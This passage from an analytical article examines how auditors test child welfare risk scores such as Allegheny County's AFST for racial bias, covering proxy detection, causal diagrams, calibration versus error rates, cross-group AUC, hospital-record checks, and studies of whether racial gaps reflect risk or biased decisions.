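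A single term for race also assumes that each record has the same relationship to the outcome in both groups. If a record predicts the outcome only for white people, as Zink and colleagues found for family histories of colorectal cancer, holding race at its average doesn't correct the error. A record can also be unfair even if its weight doesn't change, as the earlier example of unequal police bookings showed.

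### A formal definition of proxy use

Testing how well an input predicts race measures its association with race, and comparing near-identical cases measures its influence on the score. Datta and colleagues define "proxy use" to require both association and influence. They break a model into the intermediate calculations that produce its output. A model has proxy use if the result of one of these calculations is closely associated with race and changing that result would often change the output. The auditor sets a threshold for each condition.

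Auditors can use this definition to find a proxy that doesn't show up in the results. In one of their examples, a bank uses ZIP codes to favor white applicants. To hide this, it also approves people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Approval rates are then the same for both races, so comparing outcomes doesn't reveal the proxy, even though the ZIP code calculation is still in the model.

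*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* adapts the definition to models that add up weighted inputs. A component is any sum of the model's terms in which each term keeps between none and all of its weight. The two measures are:

association = squared correlation between the component and race

influence = variance of the component / variance of the whole score

The paper advises against setting either threshold much above 0.05.

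An auditor who checks only a model's whole score can miss a proxy among its components. Suppose the jail model included a second record that also adds 6 points, appears in 20 percent of households, and is unrelated to race or to bookings. The booking component has an association of 0.063 and an influence of 0.61, so it exceeds both thresholds. But the second record dilutes the whole score's association to 0.038, which is below the threshold.

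A model with 126 inputs has infinitely many components, so the paper treats the search as an optimization problem, which took under a second to solve in the paper's tests. A quick approximate version finds every proxy above the thresholds, but it can also flag components that aren't proxies.

The paper tested the method on the Chicago police department's scores for people at risk of being involved in a shooting. The researchers had no access to the model, so they built a linear copy that explained about 80 percent of the variation in scores. They found only weak proxies for race. No component whose association with race was much above 0.04 had an influence of more than 0.05 on the scores. In their model of community crime, by contrast, a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

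An auditor with the data the ACLU received could run the same search on the AFST, using log-odds. Proxies are harder to find in more complicated models. The algorithm that Datta and colleagues developed can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination. Its results also depend on the model's code, so they can differ for two programs that always produce the same outputs. This is hard to avoid, because Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on what a model computes can satisfy four basic requirements at once.

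Someone must also decide which proxies are acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave this to human experts, noting that American law does not treat a hairstyle as a proxy even when it is highly correlated with race. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies* lets the auditor exempt one input that seems justified. When gang membership was exempted, no remaining component of the Chicago model had an association of 0.033 or more.

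### Causal diagrams

Whether an input deserves an exemption depends on why it is associated with race. An auditor can set out their view of why in a causal diagram, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to mark such a diagram. The auditor can object to every path from race to the score except those that pass through a "resolving variable", which race affects in a way the auditor accepts. Alternatively, the auditor can object only to paths that pass through a variable marked as a proxy.

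Choice of department in Berkeley admissions is an example of a resolving variable. Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. People who regard the choice of department as resolving have no remaining objection, but someone who thinks the university steered women toward those departments would not mark that choice as resolving in the causal diagram.

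A jail record is harder to mark because it can reflect both unequal policing and real violence at home. An auditor who marks it as resolving accepts the effects of policing, but marking it as a proxy means rejecting the information about violence. Judging each causal path through the record separately would be more accurate, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider this tedious in practice.

Once the auditor has chosen a proxy, the test is whether changing it would change the distribution of scores:

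P(score | do(proxy = p)) = P(score | do(proxy = p′)), for all values p and p′

The "do" means that the auditor imagines setting the proxy to a value, whatever would normally determine it. Suppose each past report adds 4 points to a family's score, and living in a certain district adds an average of 0.5 reports because people there call the hotline more readily. The district then adds 2 points, even if the model has no data on where families live. In a linear model, a proxy's total effect is:

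weight on the proxy + weight on the other input × the proxy's effect on that input

The model would have to include the district with a weight of −2 to bring the total to zero. Leaving the proxy out is enough only if the proxy does not affect any other input.

The figure of 0.5 reports must be a causal effect, which a correlation between districts and reports would not establish. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the observed data can determine in general whether a prediction depends on race in an objectionable way, because different causal relationships can produce identical data. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the proxy test needs a valid causal diagram. An auditor with the wrong diagram can clear a harmful proxy even after following every step correctly.

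The legal meaning of "proxy" can also depend on causes. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz's view that an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because of its association with race. On that view, a booking is a proxy if it predicts removal only because officials remove Black children more readily, but not if it predicts removal because it reflects violence, although using it in the second case could still be indirect discrimination.

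### Why audits need data on race

An agency that leaves race out of its model still needs to record it so that auditors can measure how closely the inputs are associated with race and how much each one adds to the gap. Researchers in New Zealand excluded ethnicity from their child welfare models but used it to test the results. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis report that in one of these models, Māori children made up 69 percent of those with the highest scores but 61 percent of those known to have been maltreated by age two.

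Agencies' data on race can be incomplete or inconsistent. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes how Michigan collects it. Hotline staff take a child's race from earlier child welfare records or a state benefits database instead of asking callers, and investigators can change it later. Race is missing for fewer than 10 percent of calls. The state believes most of those calls involve Native American children, but race is also likely to be missing when a family has had no earlier contact with child welfare and receives no benefits.

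Missing race data can distort an audit, because families whose race is not recorded also have few records for a model to use. Suppose 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of other households have a jail booking, a gap of 25 points. If race is missing for a tenth of the other households, and none of those has a booking, the audit leaves them out and the share with a booking among the rest rises to 44 percent. The gap then appears to be 21 points.

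To check the race that investigators recorded, Baron and colleagues matched 220,832 investigations to school records in which families had reported their own race. About 9 percent of white children and 11 percent of Black children had a different race in the child welfare data. The later version of *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* gives 8 to 9 percent. Investigators seldom confused Black and white children with each other, but recorded most of the mismatched children as multiracial or some other race. A study that compared only "Black" and "white" children would leave those children out.

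Baron and colleagues estimate that this hid 24 percent of the unwarranted disparity in foster care placement among children at risk of future maltreatment. That figure is uncertain because the total disparity of 8.3 percentage points has a standard error of 3.7 points. Comparisons of inputs may be less affected. In the Michigan sample, leaving out the misclassified children raises the share with a previous investigation from 47.6 to 48.1 percent for Black children and from 48.4 to 49.4 percent for white children.

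When agencies have no data on race, auditors can estimate it from other information, such as a person's name and address. Some American insurance rules allow this. But the estimate can create the pattern the auditor is looking for. Suppose 80 percent of households in one neighborhood are Black, compared with 20 percent in another of the same size, and the auditor labels every household in the first as Black and every household in the second as other. Neighborhood then predicts the labels perfectly, although the labels are wrong for one household in five. If 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others have a jail record in both neighborhoods, the audit would find jail records in 60 percent of households labeled Black and 45 percent of those labeled other. It would overstate how well neighborhood predicts race and shrink the gap in jail records from 25 points to 15.

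## What can error rates and outside evidence show?

An auditor who knows each child's race, score and later outcome can test a model without looking inside it. A model can pass one such test and fail another on the same data. Most tests of the AFST use removal as the outcome, but the developers also compared the scores with hospital records.

### Whether the same score carries the same risk

A score is calibrated by race if, at every score s:

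P(removal | score = s, Black) = P(removal | score = s, white)

The only model output a screener sees is the score. If a score of 20 meant a 50 percent chance of removal for one child and a 30 percent chance for another, she would treat different risks alike without knowing it.

Chouldechova and colleagues found those rates for Black and white children when they tested a close copy of Version 1 on 14,417 records of investigated children. A white child who scored 20 was about as likely to enter foster care as a Black child who scored 18. Calibration was also poor at scores of 1 to 5. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had smaller racial differences at the low scores, but some miscalibration remained at the highest scores.

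The researchers considered recalibrating the scores within each racial group so that a given score would correspond to the same risk for Black and white children. This would have widened the racial gap in scores, because it would have lowered white children's top scores or raised Black children's. The county would also have had to use each child's race to calculate the score.

Vaithianathan and colleagues found that, under Version 2, Black children with the high-risk flag were 3.1 times as likely to enter foster care as Black children without it. For other children, the ratio was 3.2. They concluded that the model was not miscalibrated in this sense, but equal ratios can occur even when calibration is poor. If 45 percent of flagged Black children and 15 percent of unflagged Black children enter care, and the figures for other children are 30 and 10 percent, both ratios are 3, yet flagged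 Black children are much more likely to enter care than other flagged children. The researchers also reported a slight racial difference in the removal rates of flagged children, which suggests that other children's scores were still somewhat too high compared with Black children's.

### Why a calibrated score can have unequal error rates

Error rates compare children who had the same outcome, while calibration compares children who had the same score. The false positive rate is the share flagged among children who stayed home, and the false negative rate is the share not flagged among children who entered foster care.

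In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the journalists found a considerably higher false positive rate and a considerably lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. A tool can produce that pattern even if its scores are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a model gives each child a high or a low score, and the agency flags the high ones. Of the children with high scores, 40 percent enter foster care, and of those with low scores, 10 percent do, whatever their race. In this invented county, there are 1,000 children in each group, and more of the Black children have high scores:

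| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, entered foster care | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged, stayed home | 240 | 120 |
| Not flagged, entered foster care | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged, stayed home | 540 | 720 |
| Removal rate | 22% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 27% | 50% |

A given score corresponds to the same risk of removal from home in both groups. But twice as many Black children have a 40 percent risk, so the agency flags twice as many, and 60 percent of the children it flags stay home.

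The conflict is general. Let p be a group's removal rate and v the share of flagged children who enter foster care. Then:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate)

If a share p of children are removed from home, the model correctly flags p × (1 − false negative rate) of all children. If a share v of flags are correct, there are (1 − v) / v incorrect flags for each correct one. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − p, the share of children who stay home, gives the false positive rate. If v and the false negative rate are equal across groups, the group with the higher removal rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless every flag is correct.

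An agency could equalize the false positive rates in the example by flagging only 186 of the 400 high-scoring Black children. It would then pass over 214 Black children who have the same 40 percent risk as the white children it flags, and it would miss 66 percent of the Black children who enter foster care.

Chouldechova and colleagues calculated error rates for the AFST copy at a cutoff that flagged the top quarter of scores. The copy flagged 54 percent of the children who entered foster care and 20 percent of those who did not. The false positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children. The researchers thought this could make people see mixed-race families as over-investigated, but they did not take a position on whether unequal error rates amount to bias. They argued that a false positive may also be a justified investigation, because the risk of removal is not the only reason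 to look into a referral. The arithmetic above cannot fully account for the differences they found, because the copy was not calibrated.

### Ranking children within and across racial groups

AUC measures how well scores rank children by risk, without requiring a cutoff. For Version 2, it was 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for other children. In pairs of one child who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the scores therefore ranked about three more pairs in every 100 incorrectly when both children were Black than when neither was. The margins of error for the two AUCs just overlap, but the difference of 0.029 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.006 to 0.053 if the errors in the two groups are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

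But neither group's AUC would change if a developer added 5 points to every Black child's score.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure that would detect the change, the cross-group AUC. Applied to child welfare, it is the probability that a child of one race who entered foster care has a higher score than a child of another race who did not. It has to be calculated in both directions. For the invented county, counting ties as half, the results are:

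| Child who entered foster care | Child who stayed home | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.71 |
| White | White | 0.68 |
| Black | White | 0.79 |
| White | Black | 0.60 |

The model has similar AUCs within each racial group, but it is not much better than chance at distinguishing a white child who enters foster care from a Black child who stays home.

Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in a model they trained on the COMPAS data. The maker of COMPAS had responded to ProPublica by citing similar AUCs for Black and white defendants, and the AUCs in Kallus and Zhou's model were also fairly close, at 0.74 and 0.70. But when a Black defendant who had not reoffended was paired with a white defendant who had reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60 percent of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81 percent of the time.

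Their model was well calibrated in both groups, like the score in the invented county. Different outcome rates alone can therefore produce a cross-group gap. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling such a gap unfair involves the value judgment that people who did not reoffend should face similar risks of being misranked, whatever their race.

The ACLU calculated cross-group AUCs for the AFST in six ways. Some used each child's own score and outcome, while others used a household score or counted the removal of any child in the home. The results were significantly worse for Black people in all six, so the household scoring rule cannot be the only cause. Higher recorded removal rates for Black children could be another cause, as in the example. The auditors used these figures, along with the developers' own measures, to show how much the tool's apparent performance depends on which measure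 is chosen, not to judge whether the tool is fair.

### An odd result in the first version's test

Cross-group AUC also helps explain a puzzling result in the test of Version 1 without race. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that the removal model had an AUC of 0.768 for Black children and 0.806 for other children, but only 0.760 overall, even though the two groups make up the entire validation sample.

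This is possible because the overall AUC also compares children from different groups. Kallus and Zhou show that it is a weighted average of the two within-group AUCs and the two cross-group ones. In a hypothetical group of four children, a Black child who enters foster care scores 12 and a Black child who stays home scores 8, while a white child who enters care scores 18 and a white child who stays home scores 14. The ranking is perfect within each race, but the white child who stays home outranks the Black child who enters care. There are four pairs of a child who enters care and a child who stays home, and the model ranks three of them correctly, for an overall AUC of 0.75.

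Black children made up 46 percent of the county's validation sample. If their share was similar among children who entered foster care and those who did not, about half of all pairs included one Black child and one child who was not Black, and the cross-group AUCs must have averaged about 0.73. Leaving out race could lower these AUCs. If Black children entered foster care more often than other children with similar records, a model without race would score them too low relative to the others, while mostly preserving the order within each group. The calibration results for the copy of Version 1 are consistent with this explanation.

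But this does not explain why the within-group figures are so high, especially why the figure for children who were not Black rose from 0.769 to 0.806 when the developers removed race. That rise is nearly three times its standard error, so chance differences between the two validation samples are unlikely to explain all of it. The developers also mistakenly split siblings between the training and test data, which inflated the AUCs, but there is no obvious reason why this would inflate them mainly for pairs of the same race.

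The county's re-referral model has no such anomaly. Without race, its overall AUC of 0.715 lies between 0.672 for Black children and 0.734 for others. The removal model's AUCs by race may have come from different scores than its overall AUC, for example from models fitted separately to each group, or there may be a reporting error. Until someone recalculates the figures from the original data, they are poor evidence that the race-blind removal model ranked either group well.

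### How a model can be calibrated to biased decisions

All of these tests treat removal as the right answer. A model with label bias can therefore pass them by reproducing the bias.

Suppose that in the invented county, every white child who entered foster care was in danger, but a quarter of the Black children who did were safe. Suppose too that every child who stayed home was safe. Then 30 percent of high-scoring Black children were in danger, compared with 40 percent of high-scoring white children. The model would still pass a calibration test based on removals, because 40 percent of high-scoring children in both groups were removed. The measured false positive rate for Black children would be 31 percent instead of the true 34 percent, because 40 of the flags counted as correct were for children who were safe.

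Officials could also have overlooked danger to Black children more often than danger to white children. The scores would then understate Black children's risk, even though the test results could be exactly the same. This uncertainty would have made recalibrating Version 1 by race a gamble. Recalibration would have corrected the scores if Black children's higher removal rate reflected dangers missing from the records, but if harsher treatment caused the higher rate, it would have built that treatment into the scores.

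Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test" to separate such problems from prediction errors. They imagine a model that predicts every removal perfectly and ask which concerns remain. This oracle would be calibrated, with no false positives or false negatives, and its AUC would be 1 both within and across groups. But it would also perfectly predict any removals that were unfair. The ACLU raises the same objection to calling the AFST "accurate".

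### What hospital records add

The developers answered this objection by looking for harm in records that the child welfare agency does not create. They linked county referrals to records of visits to UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. These records also have an advantage over public benefits or county behavioral health data because they include families with private insurance.

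In the first test, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that 3.14 percent of children whose highest score was 20 had a hospital visit for a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. The figures for accidental falls were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent. If high-scoring children just went to the hospital more often, one would expect the two differences to be more alike. But this test included visits from as early as 2002, so an injury could have prompted the referral that produced the high score.

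Vaithianathan and colleagues repeated the comparison for Version 2 and, in one analysis, counted only visits after a referral. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a visit after a high-risk referral with the odds after any other referral. A ratio of 1 means no association. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Later hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
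| Any injury | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) |
| Cancer | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

The injury results are good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that the scores predict only how agencies treat families. Children in both groups were more likely to have a later injury visit if the model rated their referral high-risk. But the association was clearly weaker for Black children, so a high score was less able to distinguish those who were later injured from those who were not.

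These ratios compare children only with others in the same racial group, so they cannot show whether high-scoring Black children had more or fewer injuries than other high-scoring children. If 10 percent of Black children without a high-risk referral had a later injury visit, a ratio of 1.41 would imply about 13.5 percent for those with one. If the rate without a high-risk referral was 5 percent for other children, a ratio of 1.89 would imply about 9 percent for those with one. If the 10 and 5 percent figures were swapped, Black children with a high-risk referral would have the lower rate. A direct test of calibration against injuries would need the injury rate at each score for each race.

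Cancer served as a placebo test. Abuse does not cause cancer, so a score that measures the risk of abuse should not predict cancer. If it does, something other than abuse probably links the scores to hospital visits. The developers saw no strong correlation and concluded that the tool was "accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only". The cancer ratio for all children was 1.23, with a margin of error that includes 1. But for children who were not Black, the ratio was 1.68, with a margin of error that excludes 1, and it was slightly higher than their ratio for abuse-related injuries.

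Several things could have caused this. High-scoring children who were not Black may have been more likely to use this hospital, or easier to match to its records. Serious illness may also have raised some children's scores, because ill children see many doctors and nurses, who must report suspected neglect, and Version 2 counts past allegations of medical neglect. Cancer is rare, so chance may have contributed too.

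If the cause was hospital use or matching, it probably raised the injury ratios too. Dividing the ratio for abusive injuries by the ratio for cancer, as a rough adjustment, gives about 1.4 for Black children and 0.95 for other children, which reverses the racial pattern. That reversal is unreliable because the cancer figures are too imprecise, and families may choose hospitals differently for an injury than for cancer. Still, the placebo result weakens the case that the scores track abuse better among children who are not Black.

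The hospital data have other gaps. In the first test, only about a quarter of the 64,371 referred children appeared in the hospital's records. Some of the others never needed a hospital, but some may have gone to a different one or had records that weren't matched. The developers also dropped 19 percent of the hospital records because they lacked a diagnosis or an admission time. Investigations can affect the data too. An investigator may send a child for a medical examination, which can reveal abuse that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Help for the family may prevent an injury that the score correctly predicted.

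Diagnosis codes are a limited guide to maltreatment. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity in identifying child abuse and neglect* tested a model that used only insurance claims for children aged 10 and under. The model identified 98.5 percent of cases but correctly ruled out maltreatment for only 9.5 percent of the other children, and its AUC was 0.62.

Doctors' judgments can also differ by race. A 2024 study led by Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi of Stanford University found that clinicians were more likely to flag Black children's injuries as suspected abuse, according to the medical news site MDedge. If some of those injuries were wrongly recorded as abuse, the AFST could look less informative for Black children than it is. Suppose 2 percent of high-scoring children and 1 percent of others have an abusive injury, and doctors wrongly record abuse for another 1 percent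 of each group. The recorded rate among high scorers would then be 1.5 times the rate among the others, instead of twice. Wrongly recorded abuse would not explain why the ratio for injuries of any kind is also lower for Black children.

Deaths depend less on such judgments. Vaithianathan and colleagues studied deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral. Each additional point on the Version 2 score was associated with about 0.07 more cases per 1,000 records, or a difference of about 1.4 per 1,000 over the full range from 1 to 20. The association is statistically significant, but the developers did not report it separately by race, and with so few cases a racial comparison would have been very imprecise.

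## Do the gaps reflect real differences in risk?

Researchers give two main explanations for why Black families have more contact with child welfare agencies. One is that Black children suffer more maltreatment on average, mostly because their families are more likely to be poor. The other is that agencies and the people who report maltreatment treat Black families differently from white families in the same situation. Both are probably partly right. Differences in risk seem to explain much of the gap in reports, but a large study in Michigan found that agency staff treated Black and white children differently even when their measured risk was the same.

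### Comparing maltreatment with infant deaths

Nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment, so Drake, Jolley and colleagues (2011), in *Racial Bias in Child Protection?*, compared official maltreatment figures with health outcomes that child welfare workers do not decide. If reporters and agencies were heavily biased, the racial gap in confirmed maltreatment should be larger than the gap in, say, infant mortality. If poverty and other hardships were behind both, the gaps should be similar. The researchers divided the rates for Black and Hispanic people by the rate for white people:

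| Measure | Black rate / white rate | Hispanic rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|
| Living below the poverty line | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Infant mortality | 2.37 | 1.05 |
| Low birth weight | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Infant deaths from maltreatment | 2.40 | not available |
| Confirmed physical abuse | 2.46 | 1.01 |
| Confirmed maltreatment of all kinds | 1.84 | 1.13 |

The Black–white gap in confirmed maltreatment was no larger than the health gaps. The ratio for confirmed physical abuse was almost the same as the ratio for infant deaths from maltreatment, and deaths are harder to overlook than bruises. The researchers concluded that bias was not a large-scale cause of the gap, though they did not rule it out. Bartholet, Wulczyn and colleagues (2011) drew a similar conclusion in *Race and Child Welfare* and urged the field to pay less attention to bias and more to the problems that Black families face.

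A high poverty rate does not automatically produce a high maltreatment rate, which complicates the argument about poverty. Hispanic families were almost as likely to be poor as Black families, yet their health and maltreatment figures were close to those of white families. Researchers call this the Hispanic paradox and often attribute it to family support and other cultural strengths, especially among immigrants.

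The comparison also assumes that, without bias, the maltreatment gap would be about as large as the health gaps. The researchers concede that some readers may doubt this. If Black children suffered 1.4 times as much maltreatment as white children, and agencies were 1.3 times as likely to record it when the child was Black, the official ratio would be 1.82. That is well below the ratio for infant mortality, even with substantial bias in recording.

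The National Incidence Study, a periodic federal survey, allows a more direct comparison because it includes estimates of unreported maltreatment. Its third round found no racial difference, which many people took for years as evidence that agencies were biased. The fourth estimated that 49.6 of every 1,000 Black children and 28.6 of every 1,000 white children were maltreated, a ratio of 1.73. Compared with official counts, these estimates imply that agencies confirmed about a third of cases in each group. However, the survey's margins of error are wide, and it can only count maltreatment that someone noticed.

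*Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement* (Drake, Jones and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with national data from 2005 to 2019. Black children were the subject of reports accepted for investigation at less than twice the rate of white children. The gaps in child poverty, infant mortality and child homicide were larger, while the gap in accidental deaths was similar. The researchers respond to the objection that racism also affects infant mortality by arguing that biased child welfare decisions cannot cause infant deaths. That is a fair reply, but it does not address the example above, in which bias is present and the official gap is still smaller than the health gap. Putnam-Hornstein, who co-led the design of the AFST, co-wrote the study. The data exclude Pennsylvania because of quality problems.

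### Comparing families with similar incomes

Another approach is to compare Black and white children whose families have similar resources. *Racial and ethnic disparities* (Putnam-Hornstein, Needell and colleagues, 2013) linked birth records for all 531,035 children born in California in 2002 to child welfare records. By age 5, 30.0 percent of Black children had had a referral, compared with 13.4 percent of white children. Among children whose births were paid for by public insurance, the figures were 41.0 and 38.3 percent. After adjusting for other details in the birth records, such as the mother's age and education, prenatal care and birth weight, the study found that publicly insured Black children were 5 percent less likely than similar white children to have a referral and 19 percent less likely to enter foster care.

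The study's figures imply a very different result for privately insured children. Public insurance covered 48.6 percent of Black births and 19.1 percent of white births. For the overall referral rates to be 30.0 and 13.4 percent, about 20 percent of privately insured Black children and about 7 percent of privately insured white children must have had a referral. Some of that gap may exist because privately insured Black families were poorer than privately insured white ones. But type of insurance alone explains only about half of the overall gap. If Black children had been referred at the same rates as white children with the same type of insurance, about 22 percent would have had a referral.

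In their national study of children under investigation, Drake and colleagues found that Black children's odds of entering foster care fell from 1.21 times white children's in 2007 to 0.78 times in 2017, after adjusting for income, the child's age and sex, the type of maltreatment and who reported it. The income adjustment is weak because the data did not include family incomes. The researchers instead gave each child the median income of households of the same race in the same county. In St. Louis County, Missouri, that was $43,801 for every Black child and $77,989 for every white child. Within a county, this variable identifies race exactly, so the model can separate income from race only by comparing different counties. But even without adjustment, Black children who were investigated have been slightly less likely to enter foster care than white children who were investigated since about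 2012.

These comparisons are most relevant to the first explanation if poverty causes maltreatment. The two could also go together because something else, such as addiction, causes both. A better test is whether maltreatment falls when families' incomes rise for reasons unrelated to their parenting. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite six studies as evidence that the link is causal. But if such a study measures maltreatment by reports, a fall could mean either that children became safer or that their families looked less worrying to the people who make reports.

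### How doctors decide what to report

Doctors must report suspected abuse, and often have to judge whether an injury was an accident. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite three studies, published between 1985 and 2002, which suggest that doctors may be more likely to report possible abuse when the child is Black and to miss abuse when the child is white.

The Stanford study mentioned earlier, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* (Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues, 2024), used records representing 634,309 children admitted to hospital with injuries. Black children were still more likely to be suspected victims of abuse after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic factors and the type of hospital. But the researchers had no independent way to tell which children had been abused. Doctors may have been too suspicious of Black families or not suspicious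 enough of white ones, or the adjustments may have missed real differences in risk.

Researchers have also tested for bias with surveys that describe invented cases. Drake and colleagues call the results of this and similar work mixed. One study found some racial bias among doctors but not among nurses. Another found racial differences only for patients with private insurance. That fits the California figures, but two results are limited evidence.

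In an editorial, *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine*, Shapiro, Preer and Kistin (2024) argue that doctors' bias is an important source of the inequity in child welfare. They write that Black children are more likely to be evaluated and reported although race does not independently change their risk of abuse. That claim about risk is compatible with real differences in average risk. Even if race makes no difference between equally poor families, Black children can face more risk on average because a larger share of their families are poor.

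### How the Michigan study compared children with the same risk

Baron and colleagues tried to measure unequal treatment directly. They compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, meaning that a new investigation would begin within six months if the child stayed at home. They define an unwarranted disparity as a racial difference in how often workers investigate or remove these children. A new investigation requires someone to call the hotline again and a screener to accept the call, and the first investigator controls neither.

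It is hard to tell whether the gaps reflect real differences in risk, because once an investigator places a child in foster care, no one can find out whether staying at home would have led to another investigation.

The researchers got around this by using the way Michigan assigns cases. The hotline sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices rotate cases among their investigators, so over time workers on the same shift or in the same area get similar mixes of families. The researchers left out cases that offices assign differently, such as sexual abuse and repeat reports within a year. Their data covered 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators.

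If an investigator had a fair sample of cases and never removed a child, the share of those children with a new investigation within six months would be the average risk for all investigated children, including those her colleagues would have removed. Real investigators do remove some children, so the researchers plotted each investigator's removal rate against the share of children left at home who had a new investigation, then extended the trend line to a removal rate of zero. They did this separately for Black and white children. The line did not have to extend far because many investigators remove almost no one. The estimated risk was 15.5 percent for investigated Black children and 17.5 percent for investigated white children.

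Once the average risk is known, the rest is subtraction. Suppose there are 1,000 investigated Black children, and the line shows that 160 would have a new investigation if all of them stayed at home. Investigators remove 40, and 144 of the other 960 have a new investigation. The missing 16 must be among the 40 in foster care. Investigators therefore removed 16 of the 160 children with potential for future maltreatment, or 10 percent, and 24 of the 840 without it, or about 3 percent. As a formula:

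removal rate among children with potential = 1 − (share left at home with a new investigation / average risk)

Here that is 1 − 0.144/0.160, or 10 percent. The researchers calculated the same rates for white children and compared the two groups.

Across all calls, among children with potential for future maltreatment, 8.5 percent of Black children and 4.5 percent of white children entered foster care. Among children without that potential, the gap was about half a percentage point and was not statistically significant. The average gap across children with and without that potential was 1.1 points. Dividing this by the overall placement rate of 2.0 percent gives the study's main result, that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

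Baron and colleagues attribute 13 to 19 percent of this disparity to call screeners and the rest to investigators. Screeners sent calls about Black children for investigation 5 percentage points more often, but few investigations end in removal. Five extra investigations per 100 calls lead to about 0.15 extra removals at white children's removal rate of 3.0 percent, or 0.21 at Black children's rate of 4.2 percent. These are roughly 14 and 19 percent of the 1.1-point gap.

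### How reliable the Michigan result is

The result does not depend much on extending the line. The researchers also calculated the disparity under assumptions ranging from none of the children in foster care to all of them, had they stayed at home, having a new investigation. The disparity among investigators was between about 1.2 and 2.1 percentage points, compared with the main estimate of 1.7.

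The measure of future maltreatment is a bigger concern, because a new investigation depends on someone making a report. If people report Black families too readily, some Black children counted as having potential for maltreatment are actually safe, and the study understates the unequal treatment. If maltreatment of Black children more often goes unreported, the study overstates the unequal treatment. In the study, disparities were similar whether the original caller was a professional required to report or someone else, such as a neighbor or relative.

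The measure also treats all new investigations alike, whether they concern a dirty kitchen or a broken arm. If, among children with potential for maltreatment, Black children were in more serious danger than white children, removing them more often could be justified. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new investigations that confirmed maltreatment, or only later removals. That makes a difference in severity a less likely explanation for the gaps, but confirmation and removal are also official decisions that bias could affect.

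An unwarranted disparity can arise even if investigators do not react to race itself. If they removed poor children more readily than other children with the same potential for maltreatment, they would create an unwarranted disparity because Black families are more likely to be poor. Adjusting for the child's age and sex, the allegations and the number of children in the home reduced the disparity in investigators' decisions only from 1.7 to 1.6 points, but the adjustment did not include family income.

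Differences between white and Black investigators provide some evidence that a child's race directly affects removal decisions. Among children with potential for future maltreatment, white investigators removed Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than white children, while Black investigators removed Black children 5.7 percentage points less often. The difference between the two groups of investigators shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for investigators' other characteristics and where they worked.

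Baron and colleagues suggest that Michigan investigators may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes, and do not conclude that the state removes too many Black children. Their reasoning is that the disparity was concentrated among children at risk, and that earlier research in the state found foster care reduced later maltreatment and criminal convictions among children whose cases could have gone either way. They acknowledge that a full assessment would also have to weigh other harms and benefits, including how much parents want to keep their children.

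The pattern probably extends beyond Michigan. Using less detailed national data, the researchers estimated that the average state's disparity in investigators' removal decisions was between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a similar method to study Allegheny County before the AFST. They estimated that screeners were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to send a Black child's referral for investigation than that of a white child with the same potential for maltreatment.

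### Why controlling for income does not settle the question

Income can affect how much danger a child is in, how closely other people watch the family, or both. Consider two invented counties in which half of Black families and a fifth of white families are poor:

| | Poor families | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a report, in both counties | 5% | 2% |
| Maltreated children in County A | 10% | 4% |
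| Maltreated children in County B | 5% | 5% |

In County A, poverty leads to more maltreatment, and people report half of all cases at every income level. In County B, maltreatment is equally common at every income level, but people report all cases in poor families and only 40 percent of cases in other families. In both counties, 3.5 percent of Black children and 2.6 percent of white children have a report, and this gap disappears when a researcher compares families with similar incomes. But 7.0 percent of Black children and 5.2 percent of white children are maltreated in County A, compared with 5 percent of each group in County B.

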